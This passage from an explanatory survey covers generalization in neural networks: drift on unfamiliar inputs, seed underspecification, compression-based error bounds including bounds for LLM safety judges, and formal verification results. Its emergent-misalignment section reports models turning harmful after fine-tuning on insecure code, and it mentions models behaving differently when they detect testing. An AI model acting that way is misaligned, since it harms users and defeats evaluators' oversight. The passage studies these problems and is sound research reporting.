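Kang and colleagues explain the drift by how signals pass through the layers. After training, a layer's weights respond strongly only to the few directions that familiar inputs occupy. Unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer and the added constants increasingly determine the output. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the remaining output was close to the optimal constant. They also proved, for deep ReLU networks without added constants, that only a narrow set of directions can lead to large outputs.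 They hypothesise that unfamiliar inputs fall outside this set, and their measurements support this.

This is compatible with Hein and colleagues' theorem because the two concern different changes to the input. In a ReLU network without added constants, doubling every pixel value doubles every score, which increases confidence. Replacing the object in the photograph changes the pattern and may weaken the signal. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 95% confident on average on its own test photographs and 80% on house numbers. Its confidence fell, as Kang and colleagues would expect, but remained far above the 10% of an even guess across ten classes.

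Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference between drift and divergence to bounded outputs, normalization layers and the large number of inputs. But Kang and colleagues found that signals also shrink without normalization, and that drift also occurs under squared error, where nothing bounds the outputs. The number of inputs therefore seems the most likely cause, though none of these experiments isolates it.

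Kang and colleagues found exceptions to this drift only by testing. Adversarial digit images strengthened the signal and moved predictions away from the constant. A network that estimated age from faces behaved as expected on blurred photographs, but speckled noise raised its estimates, perhaps because the network treated rough texture as wrinkles. The evidence for text is weaker than for images because it comes from one dataset of product reviews, and the researchers kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could produce some of the drift.

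Where the drift occurs, a designer can use it to make a system more cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for choosing any given class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network that outputs the average rewards will abstain. The trained network abstained more often as the images became noisier, while a standard classifier never abstained. But Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet characterise when the drift will occur, so this method does not guarantee caution.

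### The same recipe with different random seeds

A training recipe is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) shows that classical models can have this problem too, using a standard epidemic model in which β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. The settings β = 0.5, D = 5 and β = 0.4, D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, but infections peak at about 23% of the population with the first and about 40% with the second.

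D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in deep learning by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pre-trained on far more data. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on altered versions of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

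| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | BiT accuracy (standard deviation between copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted accuracy on the altered ones, so an engineer could not have picked the better copies with a standard test. Two ResNet-50 copies with similar accuracy also disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs.

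Shortcut learning alone does not explain this variation. If the training data consistently favoured a shortcut, every copy should rely on it, but these copies differed in how much they relied on particular cues. D'Amour and colleagues saw this most clearly in BERT, an early Google language model. They pre-trained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. The models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

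D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a system that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. The copies performed similarly on images from camera types used in training, but their performance varied more on images from a type absent from training. The test set for the new camera type had only 287 images, but the researchers calculated that sample size alone was unlikely to explain the greater variation.

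Researchers could have predicted from theory that equally accurate models can behave differently on inputs unlike the training data. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a very wide network whose first layer is random and fixed. Two random draws of that layer give equally accurate models on the training distribution, but a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one model, can triple its error and leave the other almost unaffected. An engineer can't use the theory to predict which of the ordinary changes met in deployment will harm a particular model.

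### Later evidence on random seeds

The effect also appears in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. All runs started from identical weights, so the random seed affected only the order of the data and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The share of words transcribed wrongly varied between runs by 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook recordings and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection. The run that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. The gap was smaller for a version four times as large, whose error rate varied over three runs by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

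The seed also changed how much the system's accuracy differed between groups of speakers. For Black speakers, the group with the most errors, the error rate varied by 4.68 points between runs. The usual 95% interval, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. Ginjala and colleagues found that seeds mattered much less after training on 960 hours of more varied speech. Adding more of the same kind of data, from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings, increased the variation between seeds.

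For language models trained from scratch, the evidence on how much the random seed matters is mixed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new training runs of small models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, so that others could study the effect of seeds and identify outlying runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in seed. The models became similar early in training, then diverged, and only the larger ones slowly converged again. The models agreed more on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words.

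*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a classifier could tell which model had written a text. Models trained on the same data in different orders at first developed distinctive patterns, but these faded as training continued to a trillion tokens. Scale and longer training may therefore remove much of the variation in ordinary text. These findings do not establish that the models would agree on unusual requests, and D'Amour and colleagues found that image classifiers differed most on unusual inputs.

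### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task does not determine how it behaves on most other requests. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues (2025) took models that already had safety training and fine-tuned them on examples of an assistant writing code with security vulnerabilities. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, both released in 2024.

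Two controls narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so further training on code is not enough to damage a model's general behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code also did not produce it when the users in the examples had a legitimate educational reason to want such code, although the models still learned to write vulnerable code. The effect therefore depends on the context in which the assistant supplies the vulnerable code as well as on the code itself.

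Inductive bias is one possible explanation. The insecure examples fit a narrow rule, such as "insert vulnerabilities when writing code", and also a broad one, such as "act against the user's interests". Both rules give the same output on every training example but different answers to a general question, as the colour and shape rules did for the blue sphere. The broad rule does not fit the educational examples, because there the user wants the vulnerable code. The broad rule may be simpler for the model to adopt, since it needs no condition restricting it to code. If so, a simplicity bias would favour it.

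*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. That account has to explain why the control datasets did not cause the same erosion. The simplicity account also needs more support. As with texture and shape in photographs, it needs separate evidence of which rule is simpler. Without that evidence, it could have explained either result after the fact.

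The theorems about extrapolation would not have predicted emergent misalignment, because they cover numerical inputs that move away from the training data, not which of two verbal rules a model will adopt. Underspecification gave reason to expect that behaviour outside coding might change, but not that it would become harmful. Tests limited to coding would have missed the change. Evaluators can detect it before release by asking the model general questions, unless the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

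## Bounds on average error derived from the training data

When new inputs come from the same source as the training data, a theorem called a generalization bound can give an upper limit on a model's average error, based on its training error and a measure of how much information training put into the model. This doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch results, because the bound limits only the gap between training error and true error, and both can still be high. But training error tends to underestimate true error, because training picks a model for its low error on the same examples that the bound uses.

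### Why bounds on a whole class of functions fail

Uniform convergence, the classical solution, bounds the gap for every function in a class at once. The VC-dimension inequality does this but is vacuous for large networks. Rademacher complexity gives another bound, which depends on the actual training inputs. For two labels, it is computed by labelling those inputs with coin flips, scoring the function in the class that agrees best with those labels (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and averaging that score over all possible coin flips. The standard bound adds this average to the training error.

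The Rademacher bound is also uninformative for large networks. The networks Zhang and colleagues trained fit random labels almost perfectly, so their Rademacher complexity is close to 1 and the bound on their error is close to 100% or higher.

Other bounds use the size of the trained weights. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) calculated a recent bound of this type for two ordinary image classifiers. The bound on the error was about 300 million percent on MNIST and 4 × 10²¹ percent on CIFAR-10, far above the maximum possible error of 100 percent. Training with the usual classification loss keeps increasing the size of the weights, as in the maximum-margin theorem, so a bound that grows with their size becomes looser.

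### From code length to a bound

A better approach allows a different gap for each function. The derivation starts with a single hypothesis h, fixed before anyone sees the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, which the road-sign calculation also uses, the chance that h's true error exceeds its training error on n independent examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).

The analyst then gives every hypothesis a prior weight P(h), with weights that add up to at most 1, and allows each hypothesis a failure probability of δP(h). Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δP(h) and solving for ε gives the margin for that hypothesis:

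ε(h) = √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their chances. The chance that at least one hypothesis exceeds its own margin is therefore at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the margins hold at once, including the one for whichever hypothesis training selects.

Finally, the analyst needs a prior. Suppose a code fixed in advance describes each hypothesis as a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. Then the numbers 2^(−L(h)), where L(h) is the length of the string, add up to at most 1 and can serve as the prior. Since ln(1/P(h)) is now L(h) ln 2, the bound becomes:

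true error ≤ training error + √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the gap depends on the code length as follows.

| Code length | File size | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bits | 1.25 kilobytes | 0.06 |
| 100,000 bits | 12.5 kilobytes | 0.19 |
| 1 million bits | 125 kilobytes | 0.59 |
| 100 million bits | 12.5 megabytes | 5.9 |

The last bound is vacuous, even though 100 million bits can store only 6.25 million 16-bit weights, a small network by current standards. A useful bound therefore requires heavy compression, and halving the gap requires a code about a quarter as long.

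The calculation is easy. Wilson describes it as training a model with any optimizer, then measuring its training error and compressed file size. Anything fixed before the data arrived, such as the architecture or the decompression program, does not count toward that size. If compression alters the model, the bound applies to the altered model and uses its training error.

The code can record the results of comparisons between models instead of describing weights. In *Tuning without Peeking*, Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) adjust a trained language model by proposing random changes and recording only which version does better on the whole dataset. Each comparison has two possible results, so b comparisons can lead to at most 2ᵇ models, and the results form a code of b bits. With 10,000 examples, a permitted gap of 0.1 in either direction and δ = 0.05, their formula allows 283 comparisons,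 however many weights each proposal changes. They report gains on mathematics benchmarks from a few hundred evaluations of models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

A language model can also supply the prior. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) treats the instruction given to a model as the hypothesis and weights each instruction by the probability another model assigns it. For detecting hate speech, the instruction "Is this hate speech?" had an error bound of 0.468 at 90% confidence and a test error of 0.112. A much longer instruction, optimized only for accuracy, had a lower training error but was so improbable under the prior that its bound was 1.63. Even the better bound is barely below the 0.5 error expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

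### Replacing one model by a distribution

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extends the argument from one hypothesis to a probability distribution Q over hypotheses. In place of ln(1/P(h)), it charges the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q, which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) when h is drawn from Q. A version that Bazinet and colleagues use is:

average true error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n))

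If Q puts all its probability on one hypothesis, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the bound is almost the same as the previous one. The advantage comes from spreading Q over many hypotheses. Suppose the prior for each weight is uniform between −1 and 1, and the network works equally well wherever its weights lie within certain intervals of length 0.5. If Q is uniform over those intervals, each weight contributes ln 4, or 2 bits, to the KL divergence, whereas storing one exact 16-bit value would take 16 bits. Networks in broad regions of low loss therefore get tighter bounds, which fits Wilson's argument that flat solutions generalize well.

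However, the bound applies only to the average error of networks drawn at random from the distribution Q. A company that releases one fixed network needs either a further argument or a Q concentrated on that network.

### From small networks to language models

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) optimized Q directly to obtain non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, note that this and most related work covered only small models or networks with random weights. Zhou and colleagues (2019) used compression to obtain non-vacuous bounds at the scale of ImageNet. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) then tightened compression bounds by restricting training to a small random subspace of the weights, so only a short list of numbers had to be encoded.

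Language models posed two further problems. Their usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, has no upper limit, and the tokens in a document are not independent. Lotfi and colleagues gave the loss an upper limit by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into the model's predictions. In 2024 they published bounds that treat individual tokens as data points, which greatly increased the number of examples. Finzi and colleagues (2025) extended this work to compute-optimal language models, which are trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computing.

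Their bound limits the gap between expected loss and training loss to C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C. Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, Σ reflects how much the losses vary, and C is the code length divided by the number of training tokens, multiplied by ln 2. (C also includes a constant that is negligible for large models.)

Finzi and colleagues shortened the code by rounding each weight to 4 bits after training. The length of this kind of code is proportional to the number of weights, whatever their values. A billion-parameter network trained on a handful of examples must have a very short description, because a random seed and the examples are enough to reproduce it, but rounding its weights to 4 bits would still leave a file of 4 billion bits.

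### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) shortens the description by coding what the model learned during training. An older method, prequential coding, compresses the training data one batch at a time, using the model's current predictions, and then trains the model on that batch. Anyone who decodes the data can repeat the training and recover the model. But the code must reproduce the data exactly, including unpredictable detail from which the model learns nothing. For a language model with 100 million parameters, the prequential code was longer than the uncompressed weights.

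Requential coding uses two models, a teacher and a student, that usually start from the same weights. The teacher trains on real data. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of candidate batches from a known random seed. The teacher selects one using a rule that gives the selected batch the same distribution as text written by the teacher. The student trains on that batch, and the code records only its number. Anyone with the starting weights, the seed and the list of numbers can recover the student without the teacher or the real data.

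A choice between two outcomes, A and B, shows why the requential code is short. Suppose the student gives A a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 75%. If the teacher accepts every A and one B in three, the first accepted candidate is an A with probability 75%, matching the teacher's distribution. When many outcomes are coded together, this takes close to the KL divergence between teacher and student, which is 0.19 bits per outcome. Prequential coding with this student would take 1 bit per outcome. If the two models agreed exactly, the requential code length would fall to almost zero, whereas the prequential code would still have to encode the randomness in the data. The length of the requential code therefore depends on how much the student has to learn from the teacher, and does not depend directly on the number of parameters or the entropy of the data.

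Qiu and colleagues obtained codes of about 1 bit per parameter for compute-optimal language models. Losses below are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With 20 tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,257, the main terms of the bound compare as follows.

| Bits per parameter | C | C ln V | √2 × √C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.139 | 1.50 | 0.53 | 2.03 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

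The remaining term, Σ√C, also halves if Σ stays the same. A gap of 2.03 nats means the typical probability given to the correct token could be 7.6 times lower than in training, while with a gap of 0.64 nats it could be 1.9 times lower. The number of parameters cancels out because both the code and the training data grow in proportion to it. Larger models therefore get a smaller gap only if they need fewer bits per parameter. Qiu and colleagues found that, apart from the smallest models, the number of bits per parameter fell as a power of model size. If that trend continued indefinitely, the gap would shrink to zero.

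The theorem's expected loss is an average over the contexts in the training text, with only the next token after each context drawn afresh, so applying it to new documents requires a further assumption. The theorem also applies to a version of the model with slightly smoothed predictions. Nobody has transmitted a large model this way, because the time needed to find the selected batches grows exponentially with the KL divergence. Qiu and colleagues instead calculate the code's length by drawing batches directly from the teacher, which takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. This is legitimate because the theorem requires only that the code exists, but the reported length is an estimate. They calculate that random variation would change it by less than 1% in a typical run.

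### From a surrogate to the released model

The requential bound applies to the student, not the teacher that learned from real data. Most compression bounds have the same problem, because they apply to a compressed substitute for the model people want to use.

Bazinet and colleagues transfer a guarantee from a substitute model to the original model by measuring how often the two disagree. If the original misclassifies an input, either the substitute misclassifies it too or the two give different answers. The original's error rate is therefore at most the substitute's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Researchers can estimate the rate of disagreement from unlabelled inputs.

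A bound on a compressed substitute's error can become much looser when it is transferred to the original network. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network had a test error of 5.84%. The bound for its compressed substitute was 20.15%, and allowing for disagreement between the two raised the bound for the original to 35.06%. Bazinet and colleagues had first trained the substitute on half of the data, and the bound penalizes only the training after that. The best bound came from changing the substitute very little in this later training, so the other half of the data served largely as a test set.

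The method is more convincing as a check on small modifications. For two language models that classify product reviews, Bazinet and colleagues showed that rounding the weights to 4 bits could raise the error rate by at most about 2 percentage points. The transfer would add little for requential coding, because comparing the losses of student and teacher would require held-out text that could be used to measure the teacher's loss directly.

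Than and Phan claim a bound that needs no substitute. To compute it, they divide the input space into regions and combine the training error with the number of examples in each region. For a large image classifier with a validation error of 20%, they report a bound of 30%. But when Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to their own networks, the bounds were 87% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

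The theorem is also doubtful as stated, because it lets the model depend on the training data in any way. A lookup table that stores every training photograph and answers wrongly on all others has a training error of zero and a true error of almost 100%. With enough data, the formula would still give it a low error bound. The theorem therefore seems to need a further condition, at least when the only available data are the training data.

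### Fine-tuned models and safety judges

Bounds are easier to get for fine-tuning, because the pre-trained model counts as fixed in advance and the code has to describe only the change to it. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. Even these corrections usually have too many parameters for a useful bound, so the 2026 results rely on versions of LoRA with far fewer.

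Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied training in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. The model samples its answers at random, so chance affects the answers as well as the choice of problems. Zhu and colleagues therefore draw all the random numbers in advance. Each answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the change to the weights, so the compression argument applies.

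The teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ordinary LoRA. A highly compressed student was then trained to imitate it, since the bound's complexity penalty depends only on the final model and not on the search that produced it. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. At 95% confidence, the student's guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the accuracy of the original Qwen model.

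These margins require very short descriptions. On the mathematics dataset of 456,285 problems, code length accounted for 7 to 8 points of the margin. At that dataset size, 7.5 points corresponds to a description of about 7,400 bits, less than a kilobyte.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) derives error bounds for models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. Its most compact design changes an 8-billion-parameter judge with 32 layers using one 2-bit number per layer and a shared 16-bit scale, or 80 bits in total. On BeaverTails, a dataset of about 300,000 labelled responses, this design gave error bounds between 16.9% and 22.6% for five different judges. Ordinary LoRA needed between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, and its bounds were vacuous in every test. However, the compact judges' test errors were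 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of the LoRA judges.

Under the formula above, an 80-bit description adds only about 1 percentage point to the bound on a dataset of that size, so most of the 16.9% to 22.6% comes from the judges' mistakes on the training data. The same description would add about 19 points on the smallest dataset, which has 792 examples. However, Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula and obtained non-vacuous bounds there too.

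All these results assume that the pre-trained model was chosen independently of the examples used to compute the bound. That assumption fails if the pre-training text included some of the same public mathematics problems or labelled conversations. In that case, the description of the later change to the model no longer covers everything the model learned from them.

### Average error and rare failures

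Every bound in this section limits the average error over inputs from one source. For a safety judge, that average combines harmful responses that the judge approves with harmless ones that it blocks. If one response in a thousand is harmful, a judge that approves everything has an error rate of 0.1%. A separate bound on the rate of missed harmful responses could use only the harmful examples, which may be few.

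Lamb and colleagues also require the monitored model, its system prompt and the mix of user requests to stay the same after certification. Users who learn what the judge misses and write their requests accordingly would change that mix. Zhu and colleagues likewise say their bounds fail under distribution shift unless labelled examples from the new source are available.

Even without any shift, these methods cannot realistically establish very low failure rates. A model with no training errors has a tighter bound than the general formula gives. If a hypothesis has true error ε, the chance that it makes no mistakes on n examples is at most e^(−εn), and the same union-bound argument caps the model's true error at (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. For a 100,000-bit model with a million examples, the cap is about 7%. Showing that the same model fails less than once in a million uses would take about 69 billion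 examples without a mistake. The bound also does not show which inputs cause the remaining failures or how serious they are.

### What these bounds add to a test set

A held-out test set usually gives a tighter bound with less work. In the mathematics experiment, setting aside 4,096 problems, less than 1% of the data, would limit the gap to about 2 points at 95% confidence. This bound would also apply to the more accurate teacher, without compression. In Bazinet and colleagues' comparison, the tightest bounds came from a method that trains the substitute on a random part of the data and tests it on the rest.

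Lamb and colleagues argue that compression bounds are useful when labelled data are scarce, because every example can serve for both training and certification. However, this requires heavy compression. On their smallest dataset, which has 792 examples, the basic formula gives a gap of 19 points for an 80-bit description, while holding out a quarter of the examples would give about 9 points by Hoeffding's inequality. The argument is stronger when people compare many versions of a model, because a compression bound holds for all of them at once, and recording which of K versions they chose adds only about log₂ K bits. By contrast, repeatedly choosing models by their results on one test set invalidates the test set's simple guarantee.

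The main reason to calculate these bounds is that they help explain generalization. A test set can show that a large network does well on new data, but not why. A compression bound shows that a short description of the network, relative to the amount of training data, is enough to guarantee a small gap between its error on the training data and its average error on new data. Qiu and colleagues used such a bound to study a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Training loss kept falling, but the model's description grew fast enough to outweigh the improvement, so the bound was best after about one pass through the data.

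The explanation is incomplete, because a short description is sufficient for a small gap but not necessary. A model with a vacuous bound may still generalize well, and the bound may be loose only because nobody has found a good way to compress the model. With a fixed amount of training data, bounds based on 4-bit weights got worse as models grew, even though test loss improved. Requential coding reversed that trend for the same kind of model, so the earlier deterioration came from the compression method. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their trend may have a similar weakness, because larger students also use more computing power for compression, which may partly explain their shorter codes.

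## Proofs that hold for every input in a region

Formal verification uses a network's weights to prove that the network meets a specification for every input in a stated set. Unlike a bound on average error, the proof covers rare inputs as well as common ones, and it requires no assumption about how often each input occurs.

### Writing a specification

*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) describes a specification as a pair of formulas. The precondition defines a set of inputs, and the postcondition defines the acceptable outputs for them. A verifier tries to prove that every input satisfying the precondition gives an output satisfying the postcondition.

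Local robustness is the most common example. For a photograph x with the correct label y, the precondition is that every pixel value is within ε of its value in x. The postcondition is that y scores higher than every other label. If ε is 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, most of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph can stay the same, rise one step or fall one step. The region contains up to 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits, which is too many to test individually.

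A global specification defines a region of inputs directly, without starting from a sample input. The standard examples are for ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. In the version that researchers study, 45 small networks each receive five numbers: the distance and direction of another aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to either side, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties for these networks. One has the precondition that the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast, and the postcondition that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Engineers could write this property because every input has a physical meaning.

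### Bounding the outputs layer by layer

The simplest verifiers use interval propagation, which tracks a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. For example, if a network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval propagation gives a range of [0, 2] for y. The true range is [0, 1], because y is the absolute value of x.

The interval is sound, meaning that it contains every output the network can produce, but it is too wide to prove a true specification such as y ≤ 1.5. The extra width comes from treating the two terms as independent, when one of them is always zero. Splitting the input range at 0 removes the problem. The second term is 0 when x is between 0 and 1, and the first term is 0 when x is between −1 and 0, so y lies in [0, 1] in both cases.

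Linear bound propagation reaches the same answer without splitting. It bounds each neuron by straight lines instead of constants, which preserves how neurons depend on the same input. If the input to a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the output lies on or below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). In the example, ReLU(x) is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so y is at most 1. Both terms are at least 0, so y is too. In larger networks the lines fit less well, and the bounds get looser from layer to layer.

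Singh and colleagues give a robustness example with two inputs and two classes. The network assigns the point (0.3, 0.4) to the first class, and they check whether that label holds when each value may change by up to 0.3. Interval bounds put the first class's score between 0.6 and 2.3 and the second's between −1.3 and 1.6. Because these ranges overlap, they don't rule out a change of label. A method that tracks how both scores depend on the same inputs shows that the first score exceeds the second by at least 0.11, so the label cannot change.

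The bound also depends on how the question is posed. In this network the difference between the scores is 1.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 2ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Since x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.3, applying interval arithmetic to this formula gives a lower bound of 0.2, which is the exact minimum of the difference.

When the bounds are too loose to prove or disprove a property, a verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately, which is called branch and bound. If the network has only five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, the verifier can cut the input region into smaller boxes. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, halving every range would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers usually split on neurons instead. One branch covers the case where the input to a chosen ReLU is positive and passes through unchanged, and the other covers the case where it is negative and the ReLU outputs zero. Once a branch fixes the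 sign of the input to every uncertain ReLU, the network is linear there and the verifier can find the exact answer.

A complete verifier continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample, while an incomplete one may return "unknown", which means it has neither proved nor disproved the property.

### Why exact answers can take so long

Each of the ACAS Xu networks has 300 neurons. If all of them were uncertain, there would be 2³⁰⁰ branches, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds usually eliminate nearly all of these branches, but Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method solves any NP-complete problem in a worst-case time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

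This is because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when this clause fails (a = 0, b = 0, c = 1) and 0 in the other seven cases. A network can compute one such term per clause and subtract their sum from 1, so its first output reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

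Because the inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, the network needs a second output to detect them. This output can be the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, since each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The specification to verify is that no input makes the first output at least 1 while the second is at most 0. This is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

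NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so useful ones may still be quick to solve. When Katz and colleagues first checked the ACAS Xu properties, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. The problem is undecidable for networks and specifications of unrestricted form, so no program can give an answer in every such case.

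### What verifiers could prove in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the results of an annual contest between verifiers. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and related instances are grouped into benchmarks. The organisers ran every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for an incorrect result and scored zero if it gave no answer. The best tool on each benchmark then received 100 points, and the others received a proportionate share. Eleven teams entered thirteen tools, with two each from Stony Brook University and Vanderbilt University.

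The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors and adjusts the slopes of these bounds to tighten the result. The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 (59%), found counterexamples to 1,182 (35%) and did neither for the other 209 (6%), including one for which it received a penalty.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proven | Refuted | Left |
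|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the benchmarks. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 was the largest network in the contest, and its specifications ranged from changes to one pixel to changes to every pixel. The transformers were about 2,000 times smaller but harder to verify, even though they had only two or three layers and their designers had replaced layer normalization with batch normalization to make verification easier. Attention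 multiplies signals together, and straight lines approximate these products less well than they approximate a single ReLU.

None of these percentages describes networks in general, because each benchmark's team chose its instances. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, excludes photographs that a basic method could already verify. The sentence classifiers account for almost a third of all instances, and without them α,β-CROWN's share of settled instances falls from 94% to 91%. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, which might have favoured its tool.

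The traffic-sign results show that a network can be accurate without being very robust. One network classified 96% of German test signs correctly and another 95%. But the benchmark has 45 specifications, covering three images per network and five sizes of change, and at least 36 of them are false.

Including the verifier's own bounds in the training loss can make networks easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report 83.5% accuracy for one CIFAR-10 network trained this way, compared with the 94% that Das and colleagues reached with ordinary training. For 66.0% of 10,000 test photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network labelled the photograph correctly and that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel would alter that label. For another network, which had to withstand changes of up to 8/255, accuracy was 57.2% and the proven share was 35.5%.

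Such a percentage combines the two kinds of guarantee. Each proof covers every image near one test photograph, but the share of photographs with a proof is a statistic. If the test photographs were not used in training, the 1.2-point margin from the road-sign example applies here too, so we can be 95% confident that at least 64.8% of new photographs from the same source would have the property.

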